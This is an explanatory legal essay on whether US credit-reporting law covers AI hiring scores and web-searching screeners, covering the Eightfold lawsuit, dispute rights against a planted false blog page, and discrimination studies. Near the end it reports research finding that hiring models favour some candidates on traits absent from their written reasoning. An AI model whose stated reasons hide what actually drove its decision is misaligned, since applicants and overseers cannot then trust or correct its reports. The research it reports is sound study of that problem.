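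The Supreme Court returned to the question in 2021 in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion, one of the big credit bureaus, had compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and added an alert to the files of those whose names matched. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. The majority held that only people whom a violation had concretely harmed could seek damages in federal court. Of the 8,185 people in the class, 1,853 qualified for the false alerts because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent it to a business.

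Harrowell would easily meet this test if an employer had received a report containing the theft story. If a vendor had only stored the story, she probably couldn't claim damages in federal court for its inaccuracy. State courts are not bound by the same requirement, and some would hear her claim anyway. This may be one reason applicants who sue over hiring software sometimes choose state courts.

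### People with the same name

TransUnion's method was crude even for its time. In 2021 the CFPB said that matching by name alone is not a reasonable procedure for ensuring accuracy, although it withdrew this opinion in 2025 along with many others. Social Intelligence was already advertising a better method a decade before the CFPB's opinion. PaymentsJournal reported that the company had special tools for telling whether two mentions of a name referred to the same person, and suggested that employers would get better results from the company than from their own Google searches.

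A web search agent has more to go on than TransUnion used, because it can compare employers, cities and photographs. But it also makes many more matches. Suppose that it attaches ten accounts and pages to Harrowell, and that each match is 95% likely to be right. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. So about four profiles in ten would contain something about another person. Even at 99% per match, it would be about one in ten. (The accuracy figures are made up.)

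Nobody seems to have published how often search agents confuse job applicants with other people of the same name. The rate must depend heavily on the name, since thousands of people are called Maria Garcia and probably few are called Denise Harrowell. Most of the risk falls on people with common names, so an average across all applicants would understate it for them.

Mistaken identity is a plain error, but a screening firm that reported the planted page could argue that its report was accurate, since a blog does accuse Harrowell of theft. Many courts reject this defence if a report is misleading enough to be likely to hurt the person. A report that didn't mention that the accuser was anonymous might well be that misleading.

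### Disclaimers

Many companies that sell information about people state that they are not consumer reporting agencies and forbid customers to use the information for hiring. Spokeo added such a notice to its terms in 2010. The government's lawyers considered this inadequate because the company had neither cut off recruiters who already subscribed nor checked how they were using the profiles.

FTC staff have said that if a customer uses information for hiring against the supplier's wishes, it should not count as a consumer report if the supplier took reasonable steps to prevent that use and could not reasonably have anticipated it. The supplier could make customers certify that they won't use the information for hiring, audit them, and act against those who do. The FTC returned to the subject in a 2013 post, "Just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough", which Outten &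 Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* cites. In 2023 two people-search companies, TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate, agreed to pay $5.8 million over charges that included marketing their reports for screening without following the act.

A disclaimer can protect a company that enforces it. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a public health department in Georgia had looked up a job applicant in CLEAR, a database that Thomson Reuters sells to investigators, and found an incorrect criminal record. The federal appeals court in New York held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends its information to serve as a consumer report. Thomson Reuters won because it had made customers agree not to use CLEAR for hiring and had monitored them, even though the applicant had suffered the kind of harm that the act is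 meant to prevent.

People-search sites, including Spokeo, generally tell customers that hiring is off limits and mention the FCRA by name. The terms of the major chatbots are less uniform:

| Provider and document | Rule on employment decisions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, terms of use, December 2024 | Users may not use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material impact on that person, including employment decisions |
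| Google, generative AI policy, December 2024 | Users may not automate employment decisions that harm people's rights unless a human supervises |
| Anthropic, usage policy, September 2025 | Employment uses need human review and disclosure, but only where the output goes to consumers |

Companies revise these documents often, but under the versions in the table, a recruiter who read a chatbot's answer about Harrowell and then rejected her would have broken OpenAI's rule but probably not Google's. OpenAI could say, as Thomson Reuters did, that it had forbidden the use. However, there seems to be no public example of a chatbot company closing a recruiter's account for looking up applicants, and an unenforced ban looks more like Spokeo's notice than the controls on CLEAR.

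### A recruiter's chatbot search

When a recruiter asks a chatbot about Harrowell, several elements of the definitions are probably present. The search agent gathers text from different pages and writes a summary, which fits what the FTC staff mean by assembling. It selects and rewrites what it finds rather than just passing it along. The answer bears on her character and goes to a third party. The maker charges for subscriptions, so it works for fees even if this recruiter has a free account.

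A general-purpose chatbot answers questions about recipes and tax as well as people, so its maker can plausibly say that it did not set out to supply consumer reports. Under *Kidd*, that would usually decide the matter. Grewal's comparison with the telephone directory supports the same conclusion, though less strongly, since a recruiter would not read in a directory that someone is a thief. The act therefore probably does not cover an ordinary chatbot search, in which case the employer would have no duty under it to tell Harrowell about the search or the answer.

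The best argument for extending it relies on what recruiters type. Spokeo's customers entered a name, and the company had to guess why. A recruiter may paste a résumé into a chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant for a payroll job, which makes the purpose clear. Chatbot makers already run automatic checks for prompts about weapons and other dangers, so they could check for hiring prompts too. A company that received thousands of these prompts a day and answered them all would struggle to claim it couldn't have anticipated the use. The argument would be stronger if the company advertised the chatbot to recruiters. But no court seems to have accepted this argument, and one that followed *Kidd* might hold that expecting some customers to misuse a product is different from intending them to.

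The answer may also change if the recruiter works for an outside agency. An agency that regularly looks people up with a chatbot and sends the results to its clients for a fee comes close to meeting the definition itself, whether or not the chatbot's maker does. The agency could argue that it was acting as the client's agent. The act exempts some communications by employment agencies, but a summary of web pages doesn't obviously qualify, because the exemption covers reports based on personal interviews with people who know the applicant and requires the applicant's consent beforehand.

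### An employer-built screener

An employer that builds its own screener falls outside the definition more clearly. It assembles and evaluates information about Harrowell to decide whether to hire her, but it doesn't supply the result to anyone else. FTC staff say, for example, that a lender does not become a consumer reporting agency by using software to combine credit reports for its own use. An employer that ran Filatova and colleagues' system on its own applicants would be in the same position. Whether a company that supplies the software can rely on similar reasoning is more contested.

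The act can still apply in two main ways. The first is when the screener uses a profile bought from a company that counts as a consumer reporting agency. That profile is a consumer report, and the employer takes on duties as its user. An employer could trigger these duties without realising it if an engineer added a people-search service to the screener's list of sources.

The second is through sharing. If six hospitals ran a joint screener and let one another see their notes on applicants, their pool could be a consumer reporting agency even if they charged nothing. The definition includes businesses that operate on a cooperative non-profit basis, and FTC staff apply it to finance companies that pool information about borrowers. Companies under common ownership, however, can share outside information about Harrowell without creating a consumer report if they first tell her clearly and give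 her the chance to refuse.

An employer that avoids both would not owe Harrowell a notice under the act, even if it searched as widely as Social Intelligence did, stored the planted page and rejected her because of it. It also would not have to pay for a background-check report.

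## Kistler v. Eightfold and whether an AI match score is a consumer report

An employer that builds its own screener mostly stays outside the FCRA because it doesn't share the results with others. But Eightfold supplies its scores to other companies, and *Kistler v. Eightfold* may be the first lawsuit alleging that an AI hiring tool violates the act, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*. If the claim succeeds, employers will need applicants' permission before using such scores, and applicants will be able to see and dispute much of the information behind them.

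### What the plaintiffs allege

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed the suit in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Kistler has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. In December 2025 she applied for two senior jobs at PayPal through a link that contained "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. Neither woman got an interview from any application that went through Eightfold. They are suing only Eightfold, not the employers. They want to represent everyone in the United States whom Eightfold's tools assessed within the time limit for suing.

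The plaintiffs' lawyers, Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, base their account of the scoring mainly on a post by an Eightfold engineer. A language model first compares the applicant's jobs and skills with the job description, to recognise similar work under different titles. The system then calculates narrower features, such as overlap in skills, the job titles the applicant is likely to hold next, and resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a Match Score. The score runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and employers see applicants ranked by it.

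Under the FCRA, where the data comes from matters more than how the score is calculated. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say names LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as sources for candidate profiles. They also say that Eightfold gathers public material about people's careers, including blogs. There is less evidence for the more alarming allegations about social media profiles, location data and device activity. Kistler and Bhaumik allege "upon information and belief" that Eightfold collected such data on them, a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to prove but cannot yet document.

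The mention of blogs makes the case similar to Harrowell's, but an accusation of theft has no obvious place in a score based on skills, job titles and career paths. The accusation might make her look less like the employer's ideal payroll manager, or it might have no effect. Filatova and colleagues' system makes a separate deduction for risk, so it would be much more likely to lower her score.

Kistler and Bhaumik mostly allege procedural breaches. Before a consumer reporting agency supplies a report for hiring, it must get the employer to certify that the employer has told the applicant about the report, has her written permission, and will give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The agency must also send the employer a summary of applicants' rights and a notice of the employer's own duties, and take reasonable steps to prevent improper uses. Kistler and Bhaumik say Eightfold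 did none of this. They don't identify a false statement in their profiles, which they have never seen.

### Eightfold's answer

The National Law Review quotes Eightfold as saying its data is "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". That is hard to reconcile with the privacy policy as the plaintiffs describe it, unless customers or candidates supply the GitHub and LinkedIn data themselves. Both sides could also be partly right, since a company can collect professional profiles without looking at applicants' Instagram accounts.

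Eightfold moved the case to federal court, where it was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). By then Eightfold had asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the FCRA does not apply to software that analyses information people provide for employers' internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs' opposition was due on 18 June, according to AI CERTs' *Eightfold Lawsuit Tests AI Hiring Rules*. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that in its July reply, Eightfold said it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports, and called the FCRA a lasting solution "just to a different problem". The judge does not seem to have ruled on the motion yet.

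A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' plausible factual claims are true, so Eightfold can't win the motion just by denying that it scrapes the web. It has to show that the act wouldn't cover it even if those claims were true, or that the claims about outside data are too speculative to consider.

The case has moved to federal court, where plaintiffs must have suffered a concrete injury. After *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, it is uncertain whether applicants who can't point to a false statement meet that requirement. If the judge decided that Kistler and Bhaumik did not, the case would normally go back to state court, and Eightfold would have to defend it there.

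### Who does the assembling and evaluating

Eightfold's best argument on this part of the definition is that employers assemble and evaluate the information, and Eightfold only makes the software. FTC staff wrote in 2011 that a company selling software for processing credit reports is not a consumer reporting agency. Jon Polenberg, a business lawyer in Florida, defends the same position in an opinion article, *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026). He proposes that judges ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. He also argues that AI software only responds to prompts, so its developer never decides to assess anybody.

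His questions are useful, but the point about prompts would apply equally to established consumer reporting agencies. A background-check firm waits for an employer to name the applicant, and TransUnion reported on Sergio Ramirez because a car dealer asked it to. Control is a better test. On the plaintiffs' account, Eightfold chooses the public sources, trains the model, and keeps applicants' data for later use. The employer describes the job and decides whom to interview.

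The most relevant appellate ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). Richard and Kristin Zabriskie wanted to refinance their mortgage. Their lenders used a program called Desktop Underwriter to check whether Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, would buy the new loan. The couple had earlier sold a home for less than they owed on it, with the creditor's agreement. Three of the program's eight reports wrongly listed a foreclosure because Fannie Mae had programmed the software to treat an ambiguous payment code as one. A jury awarded the couple $30,000.

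In January 2019 the Ninth Circuit overturned the award by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that a tool's user, not its maker, performs the act. Software vendors would want to rely on that reasoning, but it is no longer part of the ruling. In October 2019 the court replaced its opinion with an amended one that omits the argument and assumes, without deciding, that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate information.

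Judge Robert Lasnik answered this argument in his dissent. Fannie Mae ran the program on its own network, and lenders reached it through a website. He compared this arrangement to a company that keeps a laser measuring device, points it wherever a subscriber asks, and sends back the reading. Such a company does the measuring itself. The dissent is not binding, but the comparison fits an online scoring service very well. It would fit poorly if an employer installed the model on its own computers and used only its own data.

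### The purpose of the score

The amended *Zabriskie* ruling follows *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* and depends on the company's intended purpose. The majority found that Fannie Mae's purpose was to tell lenders which loans it would buy, even though some lenders would predictably use that information to decide whether to lend at all.

Eightfold can say that it likewise intends only to supply software. However, Fannie Mae had a separate business, buying mortgages, and the program served that business. Eightfold doesn't hire the applicants it scores. Employers pay it for scores that help them choose people. *Kidd* is no more useful to Eightfold, because Eightfold sells its product for the use that Thomson Reuters had forbidden.

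The *Zabriskie* majority also noted that Desktop Underwriter used only information from lenders and credit bureaus and added nothing new about the borrower. Lasnik disagreed because the program had reported a foreclosure that nobody had given it. A vendor that adds a blog post to Harrowell's profile gives the employer information it did not already have. The majority also relied on Congress's plan for Fannie Mae to deal with lenders and not with borrowers, and Congress has made no such plan for hiring software.

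Eightfold has a stronger argument about "third parties". If it handles data purely on an employer's behalf, as an outside payroll contractor does, it only returns the employer's own information. This argument works for a résumé the employer collected, but it is much weaker if the open web or another customer's records change what the employer sees.

Eightfold could also argue that a match score does not describe a person. In a document the plaintiffs quote, Eightfold says the score is "not a stand-alone score" but a measure of fit with a particular job. However, a judgement that Harrowell fits a job poorly is a judgement about her. According to Akin, the tool also labels applicants as a "team player" or an "introvert", which are personal characteristics in the ordinary sense.

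### Information the applicant supplied herself

*AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a law firm's note on the case, mentions the exclusion for a company's own dealings with a person as a possible defence. Kistler entered her details through an Eightfold link, so Eightfold could argue it is passing on what she told it. Judge Grewal accepted a similar argument when applicants sued LinkedIn in 2014.

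The argument has three problems. LinkedIn's members had joined LinkedIn, whereas people applying to PayPal presumably thought they were dealing with PayPal. Harrowell spent twenty years running payroll for other firms, and describing that work on Eightfold's form doesn't make it a dealing with Eightfold. The exclusion also covers reports "solely" about such dealings, so a report that drew on even one outside source would not qualify.

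### What remains of Circular 2024-06

In October 2024 the CFPB published a circular on this kind of product. As the plaintiffs quote it, a company could be assembling or evaluating information if it collects people's data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. A developer could also be doing so if it draws on any source other than the employer receiving the score, including public sources and its other customers. On this view, even data "provided by our customers" would count as an outside source if Eightfold used one customer's data to score another's applicants.

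The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. It gave general reasons for the withdrawals and identified no specific problem with this circular. The plaintiffs' lawyers quote the circular at length without mentioning the withdrawal.

The withdrawal has a limited effect on the act's meaning because the circular never bound judges. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* ruling in 2024, judges no longer defer to agencies on what unclear statutes mean, but they can still adopt the circular's reasoning if they find it persuasive. That reasoning is strong for outside data, because collecting facts about Harrowell from several places fits the ordinary meaning of "assembling". It is weaker for training data, because using strangers' careers to build a formula is not obviously the same as assembling information about Harrowell, although applying the formula to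 her could count as evaluating her.

The strength of the plaintiffs' case therefore depends on what the vendor really uses:

| Information behind the score | Case for treating it as a consumer report |
|---|---|
| The applicant's own submission and the hiring employer's records | Weakest. The vendor can say it is the employer's contractor, though it may still be evaluating her |
| The same, with a model trained on other employers' records | Uncertain. The withdrawn circular supports it, but the outside data are about other people |
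| The same, with outside information about the applicant | Strong. The vendor adds facts the employer did not have and sells the result for hiring |

The plaintiffs have the better argument if Eightfold does what they allege. If Eightfold's own description of what it does is accurate, it has a fair chance of winning, but a ruling for it on those facts would have little bearing on a vendor that searches the web.

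The Fair Credit Reporting Act clearly covers a background-check report from a firm like Fama, whether a person or a model wrote it. An employer can't avoid its duties under the act by feeding the report into scoring software. In Bloomberg Government, Daniel Cohen warns that the act may apply when software scores, ranks or filters candidates using information from consumer reports.

### Harrowell's application if the act applies

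Suppose a vendor's profile of Harrowell includes the theft story, and a court has ruled that the profile and score are a consumer report. Before ordering them, the employer must tell her that it plans to get a report, in a document that contains nothing else, and get her written permission. She can refuse, but the employer can generally then drop her application. She wouldn't learn from the document what is in the report, and since she doesn't know about the page, she would have no reason to object.

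If the employer intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. It must then allow a reasonable time for a reply. The act doesn't set a number of days, but many employers wait five business days. Harrowell would first learn about the page at this point.

A ranking makes it hard to say when an applicant is rejected. In Filatova and colleagues' system, applicants outside the top ten may never hear from anyone. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that the low ranking is already an adverse action, which would mean that an applicant should get a copy of her report before the software screens her out. In *Goode v. LexisNexis* (2012), a federal court in Pennsylvania let applicants pursue a similar argument about a database of alleged thefts by shop workers, which LexisNexis used to grade applicants for employers. If other courts agree, an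 employer that relies on scores would owe a notice to nearly everyone it passes over.

Harrowell can also ask the vendor for her file and its sources. The act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from this disclosure, and a match score looks very much like a predictor. But the employer's duty to give her a copy of the report has no such exception, so she might be able to get her score from the employer that is about to reject her but not from the vendor that calculated it.

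Some of the underlying data may also stay hidden from applicants. In *Tailford v. Experian Information Solutions* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Experian, a credit bureau, had to disclose behavioural data from its marketing database. A vendor could likewise argue that it need not disclose browsing data that it holds but does not use in reports.

### Disputing the theft story

Once Harrowell disputes the theft, the vendor must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. This rule is very helpful against a planted page because she doesn't have to prove that she never stole anything, which would be nearly impossible. If the former employer has no record of a theft and the anonymous author doesn't answer, the vendor can't verify the story and has to remove it. A vendor might only check that the accusation is still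 on the blog, but some courts have held that going back to the same source is not enough when there is reason to doubt it.

The page itself would stay online. The act requires agencies to take steps to keep deleted items from reappearing, which is much harder for a search agent than for a credit bureau. A bureau can mark an entry in its database, but a search agent may find the page again the next time it searches, or find the same story copied to another site. The vendor would have to keep a list of deleted claims about Harrowell and check new results against it, including reworded versions of those claims.

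After the deletion, Harrowell can ask the vendor to notify employers that received the report within the past two years. That could matter if she has applied for 20 jobs. But the employers don't have to reconsider her, and most of those jobs will have gone to someone else.

### Whether a faithful copy of a false page is accurate

The dispute process begins after the applicant has been harmed, but the duty to use "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" applies earlier, when the vendor prepares the report. A vendor might argue that it met this duty by copying the blog correctly.

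The wording of the act is against it. The act requires accuracy in "the information concerning the individual", and the individual is Harrowell, not the blogger. An employer buying a report wants to know whether she stole, and has little interest in whether a website says so. Many courts also treat a seriously misleading report as inaccurate, so she could probably show inaccuracy even if the vendor had quoted every word correctly.

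That would not win her the case, because the act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures, not to guarantee accuracy. In *Henson v. CSC Credit Services* (1994), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that credit bureaus could rely on a court's official list of judgments, even though an entry was wrong, as long as nobody had warned them about the error. A vendor might want to rely on web pages in the same way, but an anonymous blogger, unlike a court clerk, has no legal duty to keep accurate records. Relying on a single unsigned page for an accusation of theft, without contacting the former employer, seems hard to defend as reasonable.

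The act has more specific rules for two other kinds of damaging information, but neither covers the blog. Agencies that report public records likely to hurt someone's job prospects, such as arrests, must either notify the person or follow strict procedures to keep the records up to date. If an agency hears something damaging in an interview with a neighbour or acquaintance, it generally needs confirmation from another source with direct knowledge, unless the person interviewed is the best possible source. Congress had good reason to worry about gossip. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill in 1969, he described a company that had compiled files on 45 million people, largely by talking to their neighbours. An agency would generally have to confirm a neighbour's claim in an interview that Harrowell was a thief, but only the general duty of accuracy applies if the neighbour makes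 the same claim on a blog.

The vendor's wording also matters. "An anonymous blog, which we could not confirm, accuses Harrowell of theft" is much easier to defend than the false statement "Harrowell stole from her employer," though a court could still ask why the report included an unconfirmed accusation. A numerical score can't include that caveat, so a vendor that deducts points for the story treats the accusation as at least partly true without telling anybody.

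It is less certain whether the accuracy duty applies to the score itself. Equifax, a credit bureau, argued in a class action that it could reasonably have read the duty as not covering credit scores. A federal judge in Georgia still let the claim go ahead, according to Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*. A credit score can be wrong because the bureau applied its own formula incorrectly, and a match score of 2.5 could be wrong in the same way. But if the formula ran as designed, Harrowell would struggle to prove that the correct prediction was 4, and she would do better to challenge the false information that went into the score.

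### What she could recover

If the vendor was only careless, Harrowell can recover her actual losses and her lawyers' fees. She would have to show that the report caused her a loss, but an employer with 64 applicants may well have preferred someone else anyway. For a wilful violation, she could instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and a court could add punitive damages. The fees can be much larger than the damages. In *Zabriskie*, the trial court added about $653,000 in lawyers' fees to the jury's $30,000 award, before the appeals court overturned both.

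Small sums per person become large in a class action. AI CERTs mentions an audit of 956,931 applications to Morgan Stanley, one of Eightfold's customers. If each application were a separate wilful violation, the minimum damages for that employer alone would be about $96 million, and the maximum $957 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because some people apply several times and some applications may be too old.

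Wilfulness is therefore crucial, and the CFPB's withdrawal of its circular could help Eightfold a lot on this point. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company does not wilfully break the act if it follows a reasonable reading of unclear text, even a mistaken one. Eightfold can argue that no appeals court had applied the act to hiring scores and that the CFPB had abandoned its own view. The plaintiffs can answer that the circular stood for seven months and that the act was clear enough without it. Even if the court finds that the act covers its scores, Eightfold could conceivably owe very little for past conduct.

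California law gives individuals more protection. The Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act of 1975 covers companies that collect, assemble, evaluate or merely transmit information about a person's character and reputation, so it is harder for a company to avoid the law by arguing that someone else did the evaluating. The act still applies only if the company's purpose is to furnish reports to third parties. Employers must name the agency in the notice they give applicants, which would tell Harrowell where to send a dispute if she lived in California.

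The plaintiffs' lawyers put the minimum recovery under the California act at $10,000, but they quote the statute with an ellipsis that leaves out an exception for class actions. A Californian suing alone could claim $10,000 for a violation, while the class in *Kistler* would have to prove actual losses or rely on other remedies.

The California act also covers some employer-built screeners. An employer that looks up an applicant's arrests, convictions or lawsuits without using an agency generally has to give the applicant a copy of those records. The rule would not apply to Harrowell's page, because a blog post is not a public record of this kind.

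### A score beside a background-check report

Ordinary background checks can also be wrong. *Class action accuses HR-Revolution of inaccurate employee background reporting* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a worker says the screening firm's report listed the same charges twice and that she had to leave her job the same day. Anyone who reads the report can see the duplicate entry, and she can ask the firm to delete it. If a scoring model had counted the charges twice, the only visible sign might have been a lower score.

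| | Background-check report | Vendor's match score |
|---|---|---|
| Does the FCRA apply? | Yes | Disputed, with a stronger case if the vendor adds outside information |
| What can Harrowell read? | Specific findings, which she can compare with her own life | A number, perhaps with brief reasons |
| What can she dispute? | The theft story | The theft story, if she can find out that the vendor used it |
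| What happens if she wins? | The firm deletes the story | The vendor deletes the story, but may have no clear duty to rank the applicants again |

A court could make the two more alike by treating the inputs to a score as part of the report, so that the employer had to hand them over before rejecting anyone. Vendors would then have to record which pages influenced each score, as Chen and colleagues also recommend to defend against planted pages. Some vendors might find this too much work and score only what applicants and employers gave them. That would be better for Harrowell than a right to dispute the page, because the page would never affect her score.

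## The Facebook hiring experiment and the rules on learning protected traits online

A right to dispute errors would help Harrowell with the false planted page, but not with her church's website, which is accurate. An employer can learn her religion from that site and guess her race and age from the photograph, but it is not allowed to reject her for any of these. An employer that did so would be unlikely to admit it, so researchers have had to send employers applications from invented people and count the replies.

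### Four invented applicants

In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) applied to 4,183 American employers on behalf of four fictitious men during the first half and summer of 2013. Each employer received one application. The men had the same career, master's degree in information systems and face in their photographs. Only their names and Facebook profiles differed. One profile belonged to a Christian and one to a Muslim, both called Adam, and the other two belonged to a gay man and a straight man, both called Mike. Management Science published the study in 2020, and the 2016 draft gives the detailed figures.

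Acquisti and Fong built the profiles from interests, quotations and other details that real members of a college network had made public. They checked that the surnames alone did not suggest a religion or sexual orientation. The résumés didn't link to Facebook, so an employer could learn an applicant's religion or sexual orientation only by looking the applicant up.

The table shows how often employers invited each man to an interview. The state rankings use votes in the 2012 presidential election.

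| Employers | Christian | Muslim | Straight | Gay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.64% | 10.96% | 10.63% | 10.69% |
| In the ten most Republican states | 17.31% | 2.27% | 15.38% | 14.29% |
| In the ten most Democratic states | 11.61% | 11.74% | 11.24% | 11.71% |

Nationally, the Muslim candidate got 13% fewer invitations than the Christian one, a difference small enough to be chance. Acquisti and Fong left the 13% figure out of the abstract they later published and reported no significant national difference. The gay and straight candidates did equally well everywhere. In Republican states, however, the gap between the Christian and Muslim candidates was large and statistically significant. It was also significant in Republican counties, where the Christian candidate's invitation rate was 22.58% and the Muslim candidate's was 6.25%.

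The Republican samples were small. The state percentages come from nine invitations in 52 applications for the Christian candidate and one in 44 for the Muslim candidate. The result held in several checks, including dropping each state in turn and classifying states by opinion polls instead of votes. But the researchers knew how an area voted and nothing about the person who read the application.

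Most employers probably never saw the profiles. Using Google's search statistics and LinkedIn's records of visitors, Acquisti and Fong estimated that at least 10% of employers looked the candidates up, and more likely about 29%. An employer that didn't look couldn't react to the profile, so

gap across all employers = share who looked × gap among those who looked

The national gap of 1.7 percentage points therefore implies a gap of about 6 points among employers who looked. The same calculation for Republican states gives an implausible 52 points. Employers there may have searched more than average, as the researchers point out, and an estimate based on one invitation in 44 applications can easily exaggerate the gap. In the 121 cases where the researchers could identify an employer that had looked, the Christian candidate was invited 55% of the time and the Muslim candidate 32%, but the difference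 was only marginally significant.

The formula also weakens the null results. The comparison of the gay and straight candidates has a rough margin of error of 2.7 points either way, which the formula converts to about 9 points among employers who searched. The experiment therefore can't rule out a fair amount of discrimination by that minority. It also couldn't detect employers who searched only after an interview. It covered technical, analytic and managerial jobs at firms with more than 15 employees, and is now 13 years old.

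### When a model does the looking

If a web-reading screener reacted to profiles exactly as the recruiters of 2013 did, the gap across all applicants would be about three and a half times as large, because the screener looks up every applicant. An applicant could lock her accounts, but Filatova and colleagues' system treats a lack of public evidence as a negative sign.

A model can also infer things that aren't stated on any page. Acquisti and Fong cite earlier work by Jernigan and Mistree suggesting that a Facebook user's friends can reveal his sexual orientation. A recruiter would need patience to work that out, but a model can easily compare hundreds of names, dates and clubs.

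Nobody seems to have repeated the Facebook experiment with a hiring model in place of the employers. The closest test is *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which used anonymised résumés with small biographical cues, such as a hobby or speaking Tamil. The 18 models inferred ethnicity and gender from these cues, and candidates with identical qualifications got unequal results. One part of the test compared each résumé with a neutral version in both orders and allowed ties, which avoided the main weakness of Xu's experiment.

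Tests that change only names or stated traits give less consistent results. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, paired candidates for 6,007 real entry-level jobs, giving one a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) added signs of gender or origin to CVs and measured how many of those CVs then dropped out of the top five. With GPT-6 Luna, between 24.5% and 50.0% dropped out, compared with 29.6% when the model ranked the same CVs again. The paper describes these effects as close to ordinary variation, although the top of the range is well above it.

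Tests that use bare CVs may understate bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a real company's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt. All four models they show then became biased in favour of interviewing Black candidates, by up to 11%, even though the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. A screener that reads the web works with far more context than these prompts contained.

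Reading the model's reasons won't reliably reveal such a bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for traits that changed models' decisions but did not appear in their written reasoning. In hiring, five of seven models favoured women without mentioning gender. The effects were only 3% to 5%, but they could decide a close ranking. In Harrowell's case, a screener might read the church's website, describe her to the recruiter as a "volunteer treasurer", and still give her a culture-fit score influenced by her religion. That influence might raise or lower the score, and the existing experiments on names and gender don't help predict which.

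### Finding out and acting on it

American law treats learning a fact about an applicant separately from acting on it. For most traits it restricts only the acting:

| Fact about the applicant | May an employer find it out before an offer? | May it reject her because of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, race or sex | No general federal ban, but asking can be evidence of bias | No, under Title VII |
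| Age, if she is 40 or over | No general federal ban, but asking can be evidence of bias | No, with narrow exceptions |
| Disability | It may not ask. Whether a web search counts as asking is unclear | No, if she can do the job with reasonable adjustments |
| Genetic information, including relatives' illnesses | It may not request or buy it, and some web searches count as requests | No |

When Acquisti and Fong ran their experiment, only some states protected the gay candidate from hiring discrimination. Title VII has also covered sexual orientation since the Supreme Court's *Bostock* ruling in 2020.

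A recruiter doesn't break federal law by opening the church's website. But if Harrowell later sues for disparate treatment, the visit helps show that the employer knew her religion. This is probably easier to prove with a screener than with a recruiter, since software can log every page it opens.

The strictest rule on learning protected traits comes from the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, or GINA. *Acquisition of genetic information* (2014), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, extends the ban on requesting genetic information to searching the internet for a person "in a way that is likely to result" in the employer obtaining it. That part of the code was still in effect in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Definitions specific to GINA*. Genetic information includes relatives' medical history, so a post about a father's Alzheimer's disease counts, but a post about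 the applicant's own diagnosed illness does not.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, explained the wording in its *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010). Business groups had wanted the ban to cover only deliberate requests. Civil-rights groups had wanted it to cover any deliberate act that results in the employer getting the information, and one group asked for a ban on searches that combine a person's name with a genetic marker. The EEOC chose the word "likely", so an employer can break the rule without meaning to.

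There are exceptions for information that an employer comes across by accident or in public sources such as newspapers and open websites. The exception for public sources doesn't apply if the employer was looking for genetic information, or if the source was likely to contain it, such as a forum on genetic testing. It also doesn't cover social-network pages that require permission to view, unless the owner lets in everyone who asks. *Social Media and Casual Conversations*, from MTAS, which advises cities in Tennessee, gives the example of a supervisor who has access to an employee's profile and sees her raising money for a parent with Alzheimer's. Learning this is probably lawful, but using it against her is not. The law firm McGrath North, in *Do Google Searches and Friend Requests on Employees and Applicants*, thinks information found through a simple Google search would usually count as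 accidental too.

A search for "Denise Harrowell payroll" is therefore probably safe, but a search agent sometimes goes further. Filatova and colleagues' system looks for long gaps in employment, and an agent searching for the reason behind a two-year gap may well find a post about nursing a dying parent. An employer that had told the agent to investigate gaps would find it hard to claim that the post was found by accident.

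Scale creates a further difficulty. If a plain name search had a 1% chance (a made-up figure) of turning up a relative's illness, an employer that screened 10,000 people would collect about 100 family medical histories. The regulation refers to a search "on an individual", which favours the employer, but after the first few dozen histories the employer's claim to have been surprised would become less convincing.

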